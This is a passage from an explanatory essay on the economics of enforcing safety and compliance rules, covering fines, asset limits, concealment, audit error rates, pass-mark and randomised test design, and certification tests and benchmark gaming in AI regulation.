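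She starts with any policy that the firm breaks and finds a cheaper one that the firm obeys. In one of her examples, emissions of 1 would minimise the sum of clean-up costs and harm. The fine is the square of the excess, an inspection costs 1, and collecting a fine costs as much as the fine. With that fine, the best policy is to set a standard of 0.5 and inspect a quarter of the time. The firm emits 1.5 and pays a fine of 1 when caught.

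Suppose the regulator instead sets the standard at 1.5, inspects just as often and charges 2 per unit of excess, the rate the firm was paying on its last unit. The firm still emits 1.5, now legally, and the regulator saves 0.25 on average because it has no fines to collect. If 2 is the highest rate the law allows, the best standard under Arguedas's formula is 1.25, with inspections 37.5 per cent of the time. As in Immordino and Pagano's model, the cost of inspection makes the best standard laxer than the ideal, which here is 1.

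The argument holds only if the regulator knows the firm's costs and is allowed to relax the standard. Arguedas leaves open what is best when firms differ, but suggests that keeping all of them compliant may then be too expensive. If a legislature has already fixed a very strict standard, she finds that it may be better to let firms break it, and that the fine should then rise steeply with the size of the violation. The best penalty may therefore depend on whether the regulator can set the standard itself.

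### Why not make the fine enormous?

A good argument for very large fines is that they let the government spend much less on catching people without weakening deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, raising the fine from $4,000 to $10,000 while cutting the probability of detection from 25 per cent to 10 per cent leaves the expected fine at $1,000. In the base model, raising the penalty from 100 to 280 would end all cheating without any extra inspections, and nobody would pay the fine, provided that auditors never convict an honest firm by mistake.

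Firms' limited assets weaken the deterrent effect of large fines. A firm worth 50 can lose only 50 to a fine of 280. If the detection probability is 0.10, its expected cost of cheating is 7, made up of an expected loss of 5 from the fine and the 2 it spends on falsification. It will cheat whenever honesty costs more than that. Firms can also limit what they stand to lose by putting risky activities in subsidiaries with few assets. Heyes describes a 1992 study by Ringleb and Wiggins that found evidence that large American companies did this with their most environmentally risky activities.

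Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining an employer for whatever its employee can't pay, and the same reasoning supports making a parent company liable for what its subsidiary can't pay. They also see a case for imprisoning employees even when the firm can afford the fine, because a firm can only threaten its staff with lost pay or dismissal. The law can also punish the dangerous act without waiting for an accident. In their example, a substandard chemical tank has a 10 per cent chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of harm. A fine imposed only after a rupture has to be $10 million, which the owner may not have, but a fine for using the tank need only be $1 million if inspectors are sure to find it.

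Some statutes, including some AI laws, also cap fines. Heyes quotes a 1988 paper by Harrington, which reports that most American states restricted the size of environmental penalties. It adds that political limits apply even where legal ones don't, because severe penalties that are rarely used can seem "capricious and unfair". Judges may also be reluctant to convict when they think a fine is out of proportion, so a larger fine may be less likely to be imposed. A legislature could make large fines seem less capricious by catching more offenders, but it would then lose the savings on enforcement that made those fines attractive.

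### Giving a small cheat a reason to stay small

A maximum fine for every violation also gives a firm that has decided to cheat no reason to cheat less. Marginal deterrence is economists' term for the incentive to choose a lesser offence over a greater one. Polinsky and Shavell illustrate it with a polluter whose waste does $100 of harm per gallon. If the expected fine is $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, the polluter has the right incentive for each additional gallon.

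The identical firms from earlier, whose costs rise with each unit of safety, provide nothing when the requirement is 8 and the expected penalty for any shortfall is 12. If the regulator cuts the expected penalty to 2 for shortfalls of up to 2 but leaves it at 12 for larger ones, a firm can provide 6 at a cost of 9 and expect to pay 2 in fines. The total of 11 is less than the 12 it would expect to pay for providing nothing, so reducing the penalty for small shortfalls raises true safety from 0 to 6.

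The lighter penalty worsens compliance when the requirement is 6. Firms that used to comply in full, at a cost of 9, now provide only 4 and accept the small fine, for a total cost of 6. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that if fines rise steeply enough to restrain large offences, the fines for small offences may have to be too low to deter them.

The regulator can reduce the conflict by varying detection instead of the fine, looking harder for large shortfalls than for small ones. This isn't always possible, because a single round of inspections may reveal violations of every size. Polinsky and Shavell argue that detection must then be frequent enough to deter the worst offences, for which the fine is already at its maximum. The same inspections also detect lesser offences, so the fines for those can be smaller.

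### Spending on concealment

A cheat that stands to lose more will spend more to avoid being caught, so raising the fine can lower the probability of detection. The arithmetic of large fines leaves this out because it treats that probability as fixed. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, models offenders who can spend money to avoid detection, and shows that the best fine is then not necessarily the highest possible one. Money spent on concealment is also a loss to society, whereas a fine passes to the government.

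Heyes gives examples of what firms can buy to avoid detection. A plant can add clean, redundant sections so that an inspector who samples at random is less likely to find the illegal outlet. In the United States, where inspectors have to start outside the perimeter fence, a firm can buy more land to keep the inspectors' sensors at a distance.

Suppose a cheating firm can halve its probability of detection by spending 4. In the base model, with detection at 0.10, this isn't worthwhile if the penalty is 50, but it is at 100. Doubling the penalty from 100 to 200 then raises the expected cost of cheating from 11 to 16, compared with 12 to 22 without concealment. The larger penalty still deters more firms, but concealment removes about half the effect of the increase.

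Concealment does more damage to graded penalties, because a stricter requirement increases the fine at stake and so the reward for hiding. In the first graded example, the expected fine is 2 per unit and θ is spread from 1 to 3. If firms can halve detection by spending 4, requirements of 4, 6 and 8 all produce average safety of 2, and tightening achieves nothing. If the same spending cuts detection by three quarters, average safety is 1, 0.5 and 0, so tightening again reduces safety, even though the fine has no cap. Kambhu's firms undermined a graded penalty in much the same way, by spending money on lawyers to contest their fines.

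Raising the fine can reduce safety. In the earlier example of identical firms with rising costs, a requirement of 8 units and an expected fine of 2 per unit of shortfall lead each firm to provide 4 units. Raising the expected fine to 3 would increase that to 6 if firms could not hide their shortfall. But if a firm can spend 9 to cut its chance of detection by three quarters, the higher fine makes hiding worthwhile. At the old rate, its total cost is 12.75 if it hides and 12 if it doesn't. At the new rate, the totals are about 14.4 and 15. Once it hides, its expected fine is only 0.75 per unit, so it provides 1.5 units.

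These outcomes depend on how much it costs firms to hide, which a regulator will seldom know in advance. Heyes describes a 1994 model by Nowell and Shogren in which firms can contest enforcement. In that model, raising the fine or the chance of paying it may increase illegal dumping, while making legal disposal cheaper always reduces it. In his own earlier work (1993), Heyes suggests changing the inspections instead. More frequent inspections encourage firms to choose plants that are harder to inspect, while more thorough ones encourage them to choose plants that are easier to inspect, because hiding is less effective against a careful inspector. He concludes that agencies should inspect less often and more thoroughly than would be optimal in models without concealment.

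## How accurate must detection be?

A more thorough inspection catches more cheats, but it may also accuse more honest firms. The base model leaves out false accusations and represents detection as a single number, *p*.

Suppose instead that the regulator audits a share *q* of certified firms. An audit of a cheat uncovers the falsification with probability *d*, the hit rate. An audit of an honest firm wrongly finds cheating with probability *a*, the false-alarm rate. In both cases the firm pays *F*. Cheating then costs *g* + *qdF* on average, and honesty costs θ*s* + *qaF*, so a firm complies if

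θ*s* ≤ *g* + *q*(*d* − *a*)*F*.

Deterrence depends on the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. If the two are equal, an audit is as likely to penalize honest parties as cheaters, so even a huge fine gives nobody a reason to be honest.

Suppose the regulator audits half the firms, with a hit rate of 0.3, a false-alarm rate of 0.1 and a fine of 100. A firm that cheats then expects to pay 15 in fines, and an honest firm expects to pay 5. Cheating therefore adds 10 in expected fines, and falsifying the result costs another 2, for a total of 12, as in the base model with weak detection. Without false alarms, cheating would add 15 in expected fines, so false alarms cancel a third of the fines' deterrent effect.

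The hit rate should count only findings that lead to a penalty. Heyes gives the example of Connecticut, where officials issued notices for about 800 environmental violations in an average year but imposed penalties, averaging $221, in only 21 cases. Even if the inspectors had found every violation, the hit rate would have been under 3 per cent.

### Larger fines or better audits

Suppose the regulator wants every firm to meet a requirement of 22/3, or about 7.3. The firm with a θ of 3 would have to spend 22 to comply, so the right-hand side of the condition has to rise from 12 to 22. Either doubling the fine to 200 or raising the hit rate to 0.5 would achieve this.

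| Firm with a θ of 3 | Fine doubled to 200 | Hit rate raised to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of meeting the requirement | 22 | 22 |
| Expected wrongful fines | 10 | 5 |
| Total cost of honesty | 32 | 27 |
| Total cost of cheating | 32 | 27 |
| Value of certification | 30 | 30 |
| What the firm does | leaves the market | stays and complies |

With the larger fine, about one firm in seven leaves (those with θ above 2.73), although all of these firms could afford to comply if they didn't risk being wrongly fined. Auditing every firm instead of half has the same effect as doubling the fine, because it also doubles what honest firms expect to pay in fines.

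A stricter standard requires more accurate audits. The regulator can raise fines or audit more often until cheating costs as much as certification is worth, which happens when *qF* reaches 28/*d*. At that point, an honest firm expects to lose 28 × *a*/*d* to false alarms, which leaves 30 − 28 × *a*/*d* to spend on safety. That amount must cover 3*s* for the firm with the highest costs to stay and comply. The table shows the highest false-alarm rate that allows this.

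| Requirement | Hit rate 0.3 | Hit rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the requirement from 4 to 8 cuts the tolerable false-alarm rate by two thirds. A regulator whose audits are less accurate than this can't compensate with larger fines or more inspections. It has to accept a looser standard, some cheating or the loss of some honest firms.

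Wrongful fines have one useful effect. Heyes notes that firms with low costs may do more than the rule requires to reduce their risk of a mistaken penalty. If one extra unit of safety cut a firm's false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.05, it would save the firm 2.5 in expected fines at the original settings, so any firm with a θ below 2.5 would gain from adding it.

### Do both kinds of error matter equally?

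In the compliance condition, lowering the false-alarm rate by 0.1 deters as much as raising the hit rate by 0.1. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, credit this result to a 1986 paper by Png and show that it holds only for people who judge outcomes by their average value in money. For someone who dislikes risk, a false alarm weakens deterrence more than a missed cheat does, because the same fine hurts an honest person more than a cheat, who also has the proceeds of cheating to pay it from.

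Lando objected in 2006 that punishing the innocent doesn't weaken deterrence when the authorities know that a crime took place but mistake who did it. The police may blame a burglar for someone else's burglary about as readily as they blame an honest neighbour, so the risk of wrongful blame doesn't make stealing more attractive. Mistakes in certification audits are mostly about whether anyone cheated at all, so the objection mostly doesn't apply to them.

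Rizzolli and Stanca tested both kinds of error on students in Milan. Each student started with €10 and could take €10 from an unseen partner, at the risk of a €10 fine. With no errors, a thief always paid the fine and so gained nothing, yet 29.2 per cent stole. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3 per cent stole. When every thief was fined but so were half the honest students, 86.5 per cent stole.

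The difference was larger in a second experiment, in which 144 students made one choice each. When half the thieves escaped, 75 per cent stole, compared with 91.7 per cent when half the honest students paid the fine. But honest students who paid the fine ended up with nothing, while everyone in the other group kept at least €10. Rizzolli and Stanca changed the starting sums to separate the effect of risking ending up with nothing from the effect of the type of error. When students started with nothing and half the thieves escaped, 94.4 per cent stole. When they started with €20 and half the honest students paid, 77.8 per cent did. Students stole more when they risked ending up with nothing, whichever error created the risk.

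The stakes were small and the players were students, so the percentages are weak evidence about companies. The direction of the effect is probably the same for companies, since a company that expects fines even if it complies has less reason to spend money on complying.

### When honest companies stay away

Unlike the students, who had to play, a company can decide not to seek certification. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) judge a rule by whether it keeps companies with non-compliant AI models out of the market and leads those with compliant models to enter, which they call the perfect market outcome. The regulator cannot look inside a model, so it judges the model's outputs on a limited sample of data. The company has to prove that its model complies.

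A company pays a fee *C* to enter and can earn *R* if it passes the test. Let α, the significance level, be the chance that a non-compliant company passes by luck. A non-compliant company profits from entering if its expected earnings, α*R*, are more than *C*, so the regulator has to keep α at or below *C*/*R*. The power of the test is the chance that a compliant company passes, and a compliant company enters only if the power is high enough for its expected earnings to cover the fee. A stricter test lowers both α and the power.

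Singh and colleagues simulate a rule that forbids models from using a sensitive attribute. Companies pay a fee equal to 15 per cent of the market's value to enter, and the test checks a model's errors for signs that it used the attribute. If α, the chance that a non-compliant model passes, is above 0.15, non-compliant companies enter. If the test is so strict that its power, the chance that a compliant model passes, falls below 0.15, compliant companies stay away.

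For example, suppose the fee is 15, the market is worth 100, and the regulator sets α at 0.05, which gives a power of 0.10. A compliant company would pay 15 for an average return of 10, so it stays out. If relaxing α to 0.15 raises the power to 0.25, the compliant company would expect a return of 25 and enter, while a non-compliant one would only break even on average.

This is a weak sense of "perfect" because it concerns only who applies. In that example, three quarters of the compliant applicants would pay the fee and fail. A non-compliant company that applied anyway, perhaps because it overrated its model, would pass 15 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not allow for companies that avoid risk, reason badly or coordinate with one another. They also warn that making companies prove compliance may raise the cost of entry and favour large incumbents.

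Their main theorem shows that for some rules, no test can produce the perfect outcome. A test can do so only if the evidence distributions that break the rule form a closed, convex set, which means that any random mixture of failing models must also fail. Suppose a rule requires a medical model to be at least 65 per cent accurate for each of two groups of patients. One model scores 90 and 50 per cent, another scores 50 and 90, and both fail. A company can pass without improving either model by sending each case to one of the two at random, which gives 70 per cent accuracy for both groups.

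If the regulator refuses the mixture, it must also refuse an honest company whose single model scores 70 per cent for both groups, because the evidence looks the same. According to Singh and colleagues, rules with several separate pass marks usually have this problem. A pass mark for a weighted average of the groups' scores would avoid it, but could let a company serve one group badly. Whether the mixture counts as gaming is debatable, since each group does get 70 per cent accuracy.

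More evidence can reduce both kinds of error. In one experiment, two models had to tell landbirds from waterbirds in photographs. Most waterbirds in the training pictures appeared against water, and the rule forbade relying on the background. As the regulator examined more pictures, the compliant model's licence rose in value to the maximum of 250, while the non-compliant model's licence never recovered the fee of 15.

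More data doesn't correct a biased measurement. In a simulated fairness rule, the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions had to be below 0.6. The regulator's statistic tended to overstate the gap, and companies entered only if their true gap was about 0.45 or less, so a company with a gap of 0.5 had reason to stay out even though it met the rule.

### When larger lies are easier to catch

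If larger violations are easier to detect, as Jones suggested, a stricter requirement makes cheating riskier for firms that provide no safety, because they must overstate their safety by more.

Suppose an audit flags 10 per cent of honest firms, and the chance of being flagged rises by 5 percentage points for each unit of shortfall, up to 50 per cent. The regulator still audits half the firms and fines those flagged 100.

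| Safety delivered | Requirement 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate fixed at 0.3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hit rate rising with the shortfall, up to 0.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Until the requirement reaches 8, each increase also makes cheats easier to catch, so tightening works. Above 8, the detection rate stops rising but honest compliance keeps getting more expensive, so tightening backfires again. A regulator in this position needs to know the level at which its audits stop improving.

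Firms may respond by telling smaller lies. Take the identical firms from the discussion of graded penalties, for which a true level of *x* costs *x*²/4. When the requirement is 6, they all comply. When it rises to 8, complying costs 16, while providing 5 and hiding the shortfall of 3 costs 15.75 (6.25 for safety, 2 for falsification and 7.5 in extra expected fines), so every firm cheats this way. Tightening the rule therefore lowers true safety from 6 to 5. An audit now flags a cheating firm only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an honest firm.

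Small violations appear to have been common under American air pollution law. Heyes cites an early White House study that found 65 per cent of industrial sources in violation, but only 11 per cent of the time, with excess emissions equal to 10 per cent of the standard. An inspector visiting on a random day would usually have found nothing wrong. Many of these violations may have been breakdowns rather than cheating, which would make cheats even harder to identify.

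### Most flagged firms may be honest

An audit with a hit rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 is five times as likely to flag a cheat as an honest firm. It doesn't follow that most of the firms it flags are cheats. By Bayes' rule, if a share *c* of the audited firms cheat, then

honest share of flagged firms = (1 − *c*)*a* / [(1 − *c*)*a* + *cd*].

| Cheats among 1,000 audited firms | Cheats flagged | Honest firms flagged | Honest share of flagged firms |
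|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 250 | 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 50 | 90 | 64% |
| 10 | 5 | 99 | 95% |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100% |

As deterrence improves, a larger share of the penalties falls on honest firms, and if no firm cheats, every fine is a mistake. A regulator that noticed this might reasonably want to stop fining the firms it flags, but then cheating would become profitable again.

One remedy is to demand more proof and raise the fine. If a firm is fined only when it fails two independent checks, the hit rate falls to 0.25 and the false-alarm rate to 0.01. The fine must then rise from 100 to about 167 for firms to keep accepting compliance costs of up to 22, but an honest firm's expected wrongful fines fall from 5 to about 0.8. Even so, if only 1 per cent of firms cheat, about four fifths of those that fail both checks are honest.

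The benefit also depends on the two checks having unrelated errors. A car that emits more on steep hills for innocent reasons will also fail a second hill test, so the second check should examine something else, such as the engine software. The larger fine may exceed what a firm can pay.

Alternatively, the regulator can treat a first finding as a reason to look harder. Heyes describes a 1988 model by Harrington in which a firm caught once pays nothing but faces the maximum penalty for another violation until it passes an inspection. Heyes notes that such schemes can cope with occasional false alarms. In the simplest version, though, firms comply only while they face the maximum penalty, so the regulator accepts much less compliance in exchange for fewer wrongful penalties.

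### Auditors who expect honesty

So far we have assumed a fixed audit frequency, but an agency with other work to do will look for cheating only when it expects to find some.

Suppose all firms have a θ of 2 and the requirement is 6, so honesty costs 12. The hit rate is 0.5, the false-alarm rate is 0.1, the fine is 100 and falsifying costs 2. Firms are then indifferent between honesty and cheating when the agency audits 25 per cent of them. An audit costs the agency 1, and it values catching a cheat at 20, in public credit for instance. Auditing is worth the agency's while only if

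*c* × 0.5 × 20 ≥ 1,

which means that at least 10 per cent of firms must be cheating. If fewer cheat, the agency cuts back its audits and cheating becomes profitable. If more do, it audits more and cheating stops paying. The two sides balance when 10 per cent of firms cheat and the agency audits 25 per cent, which delivers an average safety of 5.4.

Doubling the fine doesn't change the amount of cheating in this situation, because the agency responds by auditing half as many firms. A smaller risk of a larger fine is enough to keep firms indifferent between cheating and complying. Better detection reduces cheating because it makes each audit more rewarding for the agency. With a hit rate of 0.8, cheating falls to about 6 per cent.

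An agency that responds in this way can also keep a stricter requirement from backfiring. If the requirement rises to 8, cheating becomes more tempting and the agency increases its audits to 35 per cent. The share of cheats stays at 10 per cent, and safety delivered rises from 5.4 to 7.2. If the budget limited audits to 25 per cent, every firm would cheat at the new requirement.

The agency would do better still by committing to its audits in advance. At a requirement of 6, a binding promise to audit 26 per cent of firms makes honesty cheaper than cheating for all of them. Cheating then disappears, and the agency audits one more firm in every hundred. But each audit now costs the agency 1 and catches no cheaters, and every firm it flags is innocent. Officials will be tempted to skip the audits to save money, and firms that expect them to do so will cheat.

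A legislature can make the promise to audit more credible by writing the number of audits into law, paying for them from a separate fund and having an outside body choose the firms at random. Paying inspectors for each firm they flag would also keep them looking for cheating, but it would give them a reason to accuse honest firms. That would weaken deterrence, which depends on cheating firms being more likely to be flagged than honest ones. It would be safer to pay inspectors for each audit and test whether they are still careful by including some results known to be falsified.

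The standard itself also affects how hard enforcers look. According to *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement*, controlling enforcement costs requires a standard that differs somewhat from the level at which the cost of one more unit of care equals its benefit. Under such a standard, the highest possible fine may leave society worse off.

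## Can a test be designed so that cheating does not pay?

So far the regulator has set the pass mark equal to the requirement and relied on audits and fines to deter cheating. It can also redesign the test, starting with the pass mark.

A regulator can raise the pass mark to offset inflated results without requiring safer products. For example, it might keep the requirement at 4 but raise the pass mark to 6 because it expects makers to inflate their results by about 2. This differs from raising the requirement from 4 to 6, which a regulator would do if it wanted safer products.

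### A pass mark above the requirement

Perez-Richet and Skreta work out the best test for a regulator that expects falsification. Each product has a true safety level, which its maker cannot change. The regulator wants to approve products at 0 or above and reject the rest. Every maker wants approval, which is worth 1. The regulator announces a test, which sets the chance of approval for each measured result. The maker can then secretly make its product test as if it had a different level, at a cost that rises with the distance from the true level. This cost can include expected fines, which is how the model accounts for imperfect detection.

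Suppose products' true safety levels are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and falsifying costs 2 per unit. If the pass mark is 0, the maker of a product at −0.3 will spend 0.6 to reach it, because approval is worth more than that. Every maker with a product between −0.5 and 0 does the same, so half of all unsafe products pass.

Now suppose the regulator raises the pass mark to 0.5 but still wants to approve everything at 0 or above. The maker of an unsafe product would have to spend more than 1 to reach 0.5, so it gives up. A product at 0.3 also falls short, but its maker spends 0.4 to close the gap. The regulator therefore approves every safe product and no unsafe ones.

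Perez-Richet and Skreta call this inflation of safe products' results "productive falsification" and show that the best test has to rely on it. The makers of safe products pay for the test's accuracy. In the example, falsification costs them, as a group, a quarter of what approval is worth to them. If falsifying cost 1 per unit, the pass mark would have to be 1, and they would lose half.

A maker that refuses to falsify fails the test with a product at 0.3. This is hard to defend where falsification is a crime, because the regulator would be relying on makers to commit it. It is easier to accept when the gaming is legal, such as sending the lightest version of a car to the laboratory, which a regulator can assume every maker does.

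### When falsification is cheap

If falsifying costs only 0.8 per unit, the maker of a product at −0.1 can reach the highest level, 1, for 0.88. The regulator gains nothing by setting the pass mark above 1, since no product's true level is higher than that. With the pass mark at 1, every product above −0.25 passes.

Perez-Richet and Skreta's solution is to approve some of the products that fail, at random. The maker of the product at −0.1 would gain 0.12 by falsifying, so a 12 per cent chance of approval for an honest result leaves it with no reason to. In general, a measured result of *t* gets approval with probability

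1 − 0.8 × (1 − *t*),

or zero if this is negative. For unsafe products, the chance falls from 0.2 just below the requirement to zero at −0.25. Their makers have nothing to gain by falsifying, while the makers of safe products still inflate their results to 1 and pass for certain. The regulator now approves 2.5 per cent of unsafe products instead of 25 per cent.

| Cost of falsifying, per unit | Unsafe products approved with a pass mark of 0 | Best pass mark | Unsafe products approved at that mark | With random approval of some failures |
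|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 1 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 40% |

Under this rule, makers do exactly as well by falsifying as by being honest, and Perez-Richet and Skreta assume that each maker does what the regulator prefers. The regulator can give makers of safe products a definite reason to inflate their results by lowering the chance of approval for results between 0 and 1.

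When falsifying costs very little and most products are unsafe, the best test also rejects some safe products. Suppose products' true levels are spread evenly from −3 to 1 and falsifying costs 0.3 per unit. The regulator should then approve even the top result only 60 per cent of the time. A higher approval rate would help all products between −1 and 1 equally, so the benefit from approving more safe products would be cancelled by the harm from approving more unsafe ones. It would also let in some products below −1, all of which are unsafe. If falsifying is free, no test of this kind gives the regulator any information.

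A regulator would struggle to defend approving a product whose test result shows it is unsafe. In the model, the official who decides sees only a recommendation to approve or reject, and following it is worthwhile on average. An official who saw a result of −0.1 would refuse approval, and makers who expected that would go back to falsifying. The testing body therefore has to keep the results confidential. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) also separates testing from deciding, and finds that in several leading cases a rule based on scores is optimal even if a third party makes the final decision without committing to it beforehand.

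### Why a flat cost changes the result

In the base model, falsifying costs the same however far a product falls below the pass mark. Suppose that cost is 0.8 and approval is still worth 1. Every maker whose product is below the pass mark then falsifies and passes, wherever the mark is. Raising the mark from 0 to 0.5 keeps out no unsafe products, and makers of safe products between those levels must each pay 0.8 to falsify. If the cost is above 1, nobody falsifies, so a pass mark equal to the requirement approves exactly the safe products, and a higher one would reject some safe products without keeping out any more unsafe ones.

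Random approval still helps when falsification costs the same regardless of its size. Giving every failing product a 20 per cent chance of approval removes the reason to falsify, but the regulator then approves a fifth of all unsafe products, including the most dangerous. Perez-Richet and Skreta exclude this case by assuming that a larger falsification always costs more.

In the base model, makers also choose how safe to make their products. In its first worked example, detection is at 0.10 and the requirement is 4. If the regulator keeps that requirement but raises the pass mark to 6 as a precaution against cheating, an honest maker has to build a product with a true level of 6. This makes cheating the cheaper option for half the makers, and the average true level falls from 4 to 3.

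If the cost of cheating grows quickly enough with the gap, a higher pass mark can help in both models, as it did for the identical firms under a squared penalty. This can hold even if part of the cost is flat. In the example with levels from −1 to 1, if falsifying costs 0.5 plus 0.5 per unit, a pass mark of 1 still separates safe products from unsafe ones perfectly.

A regulator therefore needs to know how much more it costs to fake a large improvement than a small one. Perez-Richet and Skreta suggest stricter pass marks for emissions tests. But with Volkswagen's software, a larger deception seems to have cost little more, because once engineers had written the software, it could run the emission controls in full during any test it recognised. The car with the urea system would have passed in the laboratory even if the limit had been halved. A stricter pass mark seems better suited to gaming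 with hard tyres or a lighter car, which can lower a reading only so far and probably costs more with each further reduction.

### When makers improve their products

A regulator that suspects inflated results may misjudge how makers will respond to a higher pass mark. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) compare applicants who only fake their attributes with applicants who improve them. Their examiner has two criteria and wants to accept as many qualified applicants as possible without accepting any unqualified ones. The examiner should set pass marks stricter than the criteria if applicants fake, but equal to the criteria if they improve.

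The example with a cost of 2 per unit shows why, if the money now buys real safety. With a pass mark of 0, makers bring every product above −0.5 up to the requirement, so 75 per cent of products pass and all of them are safe. With a pass mark of 0.5, only 50 per cent pass. Those products are safer on average, but Qiu and Shan's examiner does not value safety beyond the requirement. The best pass mark is therefore 0, even though it let through half the unsafe products when makers spent the money on falsification.

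### Letting falsification devalue the result

Perez-Richet and Skreta consider a technology that shows the regulator how often a maker falsifies. If the regulator can commit to rejecting any maker it catches falsifying, it gets perfect results. If it can't make that commitment, detection still helps, because the regulator trusts a good result less when it knows that some good results are false.

Suppose a maker has 100 products, of which 30 are safe and 70 unsafe. The regulator gains 1 by approving a safe product and loses 1 by approving an unsafe one, and the maker loses nothing by falsifying results. If the only possible results are pass and fail, the maker disguises 30 unsafe products as safe. The regulator knows that 30 of the 60 passes are false but not which ones, so approving all 60 gains it nothing overall.

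Now the regulator adds a middle grade. The test gives a safe product the top grade two thirds of the time and the middle grade otherwise. It gives an unsafe product the middle grade one time in seven and the bottom grade otherwise. If the maker is honest, the grades come out as follows.

| Grade | Safe products | Unsafe products | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 20 | 0 | approve |
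| Middle | 10 | 10 | just worth approving |
| Bottom | 0 | 60 | reject |

Without falsifying, the maker gets 40 approvals. If it disguises even one unsafe product as safe, the middle grade will on average contain more unsafe products than safe ones, so the regulator will stop approving that grade and the maker will lose 20 approvals. The maker can disguise up to 30 unsafe products before the regulator stops approving the top grade too. Of those 30, 20 will get the top grade, which brings the total back to 40, so the maker gains nothing by falsifying. If it doesn't falsify, the regulator approves all 30 safe products and 10 unsafe ones, for a net gain of 20, compared with 30 if it knew every product's true level.

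The best test of this kind has a continuous range of grades. Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that when there are just two true levels, this test always achieves at least half the value of perfect information, even if falsification is free. In their calculations, a test with three grades achieves at least 80 per cent of what the best test does. Their model assumes that the regulator observes the rate of falsification exactly. They expect the method to keep working when detection is imperfect, but they don't model that case. In the example, if the audit were too small to notice a few disguised products, the maker could cheat a little without reducing the middle grade's value.

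### Giving the score less weight

In these examples, falsification costs every maker the same amount, and the regulator knows that amount. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study the case where some people are better at gaming than others and the decision-maker can't tell which ones. A high score may then come from high quality or from skill at gaming.

Their decision-maker uses the score on a sliding scale, as a bank does when it bases interest rates on credit scores. If the score has a weight of β in the decision, then in the simplest version

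score = true quality + β × gaming ability.

The more a score matters, the more people inflate it. Suppose a bank should give borrowers' scores a weight of 1 if nobody games them. Gaming makes the scores less informative, so the bank lowers the weight. It eventually settles at the weight that is best for the data it then receives, say 0.7. Frankel and Kartik prove that the bank should set the weight lower still, perhaps at 0.6.

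Lowering the weight slightly from 0.7 has almost no direct effect on the bank's accuracy, because 0.7 makes the best use of the existing data and small departures from an optimum matter little. But the lower weight also reduces gaming, which makes the scores more informative. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1 and gaming ability, which is unrelated to quality, has a variance of 0.875. After the bank subtracts the average inflation, its mean squared error is 0.875 with a weight of 1, 0.30 with 0.7 and 0.27 with 0.6. Most of the improvement comes from allowing for gaming at all. Lowering the weight from 0.7 to 0.6 removes about a tenth of the remaining error.

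The bank will find it hard to keep the weight at 0.6. Borrowers now game less, so the best weight for the new data is about 0.75, and the bank is tempted to raise the weight to that level. Competition adds to the temptation, because a bank that ignores useful information loses out to its rivals. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could improve the outcome in such a market.

If everyone had the same gaming ability, the bank could subtract the inflation and would have no reason to put less weight on the score. Frankel and Kartik's result also doesn't carry over directly to a pass mark, where a tiny difference in score can decide whether a company passes. A regulator could get a similar effect by making a company's duties increase gradually with its score, or by relying more on evidence that is harder to fake. But Frankel and Kartik leave out real improvement, and a lower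 weight would also reduce the reward for improving.

### How intensively can a regulator test?

Testing more often to prevent cheating also gives a bad candidate more reason to imitate a good one. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer with a worker on probation, and mentions a regulator auditing a firm as another application. A good worker always works hard. A bad one can shirk at no cost or imitate a good one at a cost of *c* per month. The employer chooses how quickly hard work leads to a conclusive pass and how quickly shirking leads to a conclusive fail.

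These tests can tell the two types apart only while bad workers shirk. If passes or fails arrive too quickly, a bad worker prefers to imitate, and both types then produce the same results. Let *H* be the value of being hired, *F* the value of being fired and λ the monthly rate of both passes and fails. Bad workers keep shirking only if

λ ≤ *c* / (*H* − *F*).

Suppose being hired is worth 1, being fired is worth −1 and each month of imitation is worth −0.5. The employer can then set λ no higher than 0.25, so a result takes at least four months on average. If the stakes double, it takes at least eight.

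This test is worthwhile only if probation costs less than 0.125 a month, assuming the employer gains 1 by hiring a good worker, loses 1 by hiring a bad one, and thinks the two equally likely. If probation costs more, the employer should hire or fire at once and accept the risk of a mistake. If the employer does use probation, it eventually hires only good workers and fires only bad ones, but its decisions take longer.

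The employer can also choose which workers wait longer for a decision. In Cetemen and Dilmé's model, it usually starts by looking only for passes or only for fails. Looking for passes gives good workers a quicker decision and leaves bad ones waiting, and looking for fails does the reverse. While no result arrives, the tests become less intense and the employer's opinion of the worker drifts until it settles at a certain level. The employer then looks for passes and fails at the same rate, as in the example above, until a result arrives. An employer that could commit itself in advance would instead keep the same test throughout, even when it was nearly certain of the worker's type. That policy is hard to stick to, just as an agency is tempted to skip audits once firms are honest.

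The limit on testing matters less if imitating a good candidate requires behaving well. A factory that runs its filters whenever it might be tested pollutes less while the testing lasts. Cetemen and Dilmé's model leaves out this benefit because the employer in it places no value on hard work itself.

### Secret and random tests

A regulator can also make a test harder to game by keeping its contents secret. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang et al., 2026) applies this idea to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which AI developers compare their models. A developer that knows the tasks can train its model to do well on them and neglect everything else. It doesn't have to falsify anything, because the model does get better at the published tasks.

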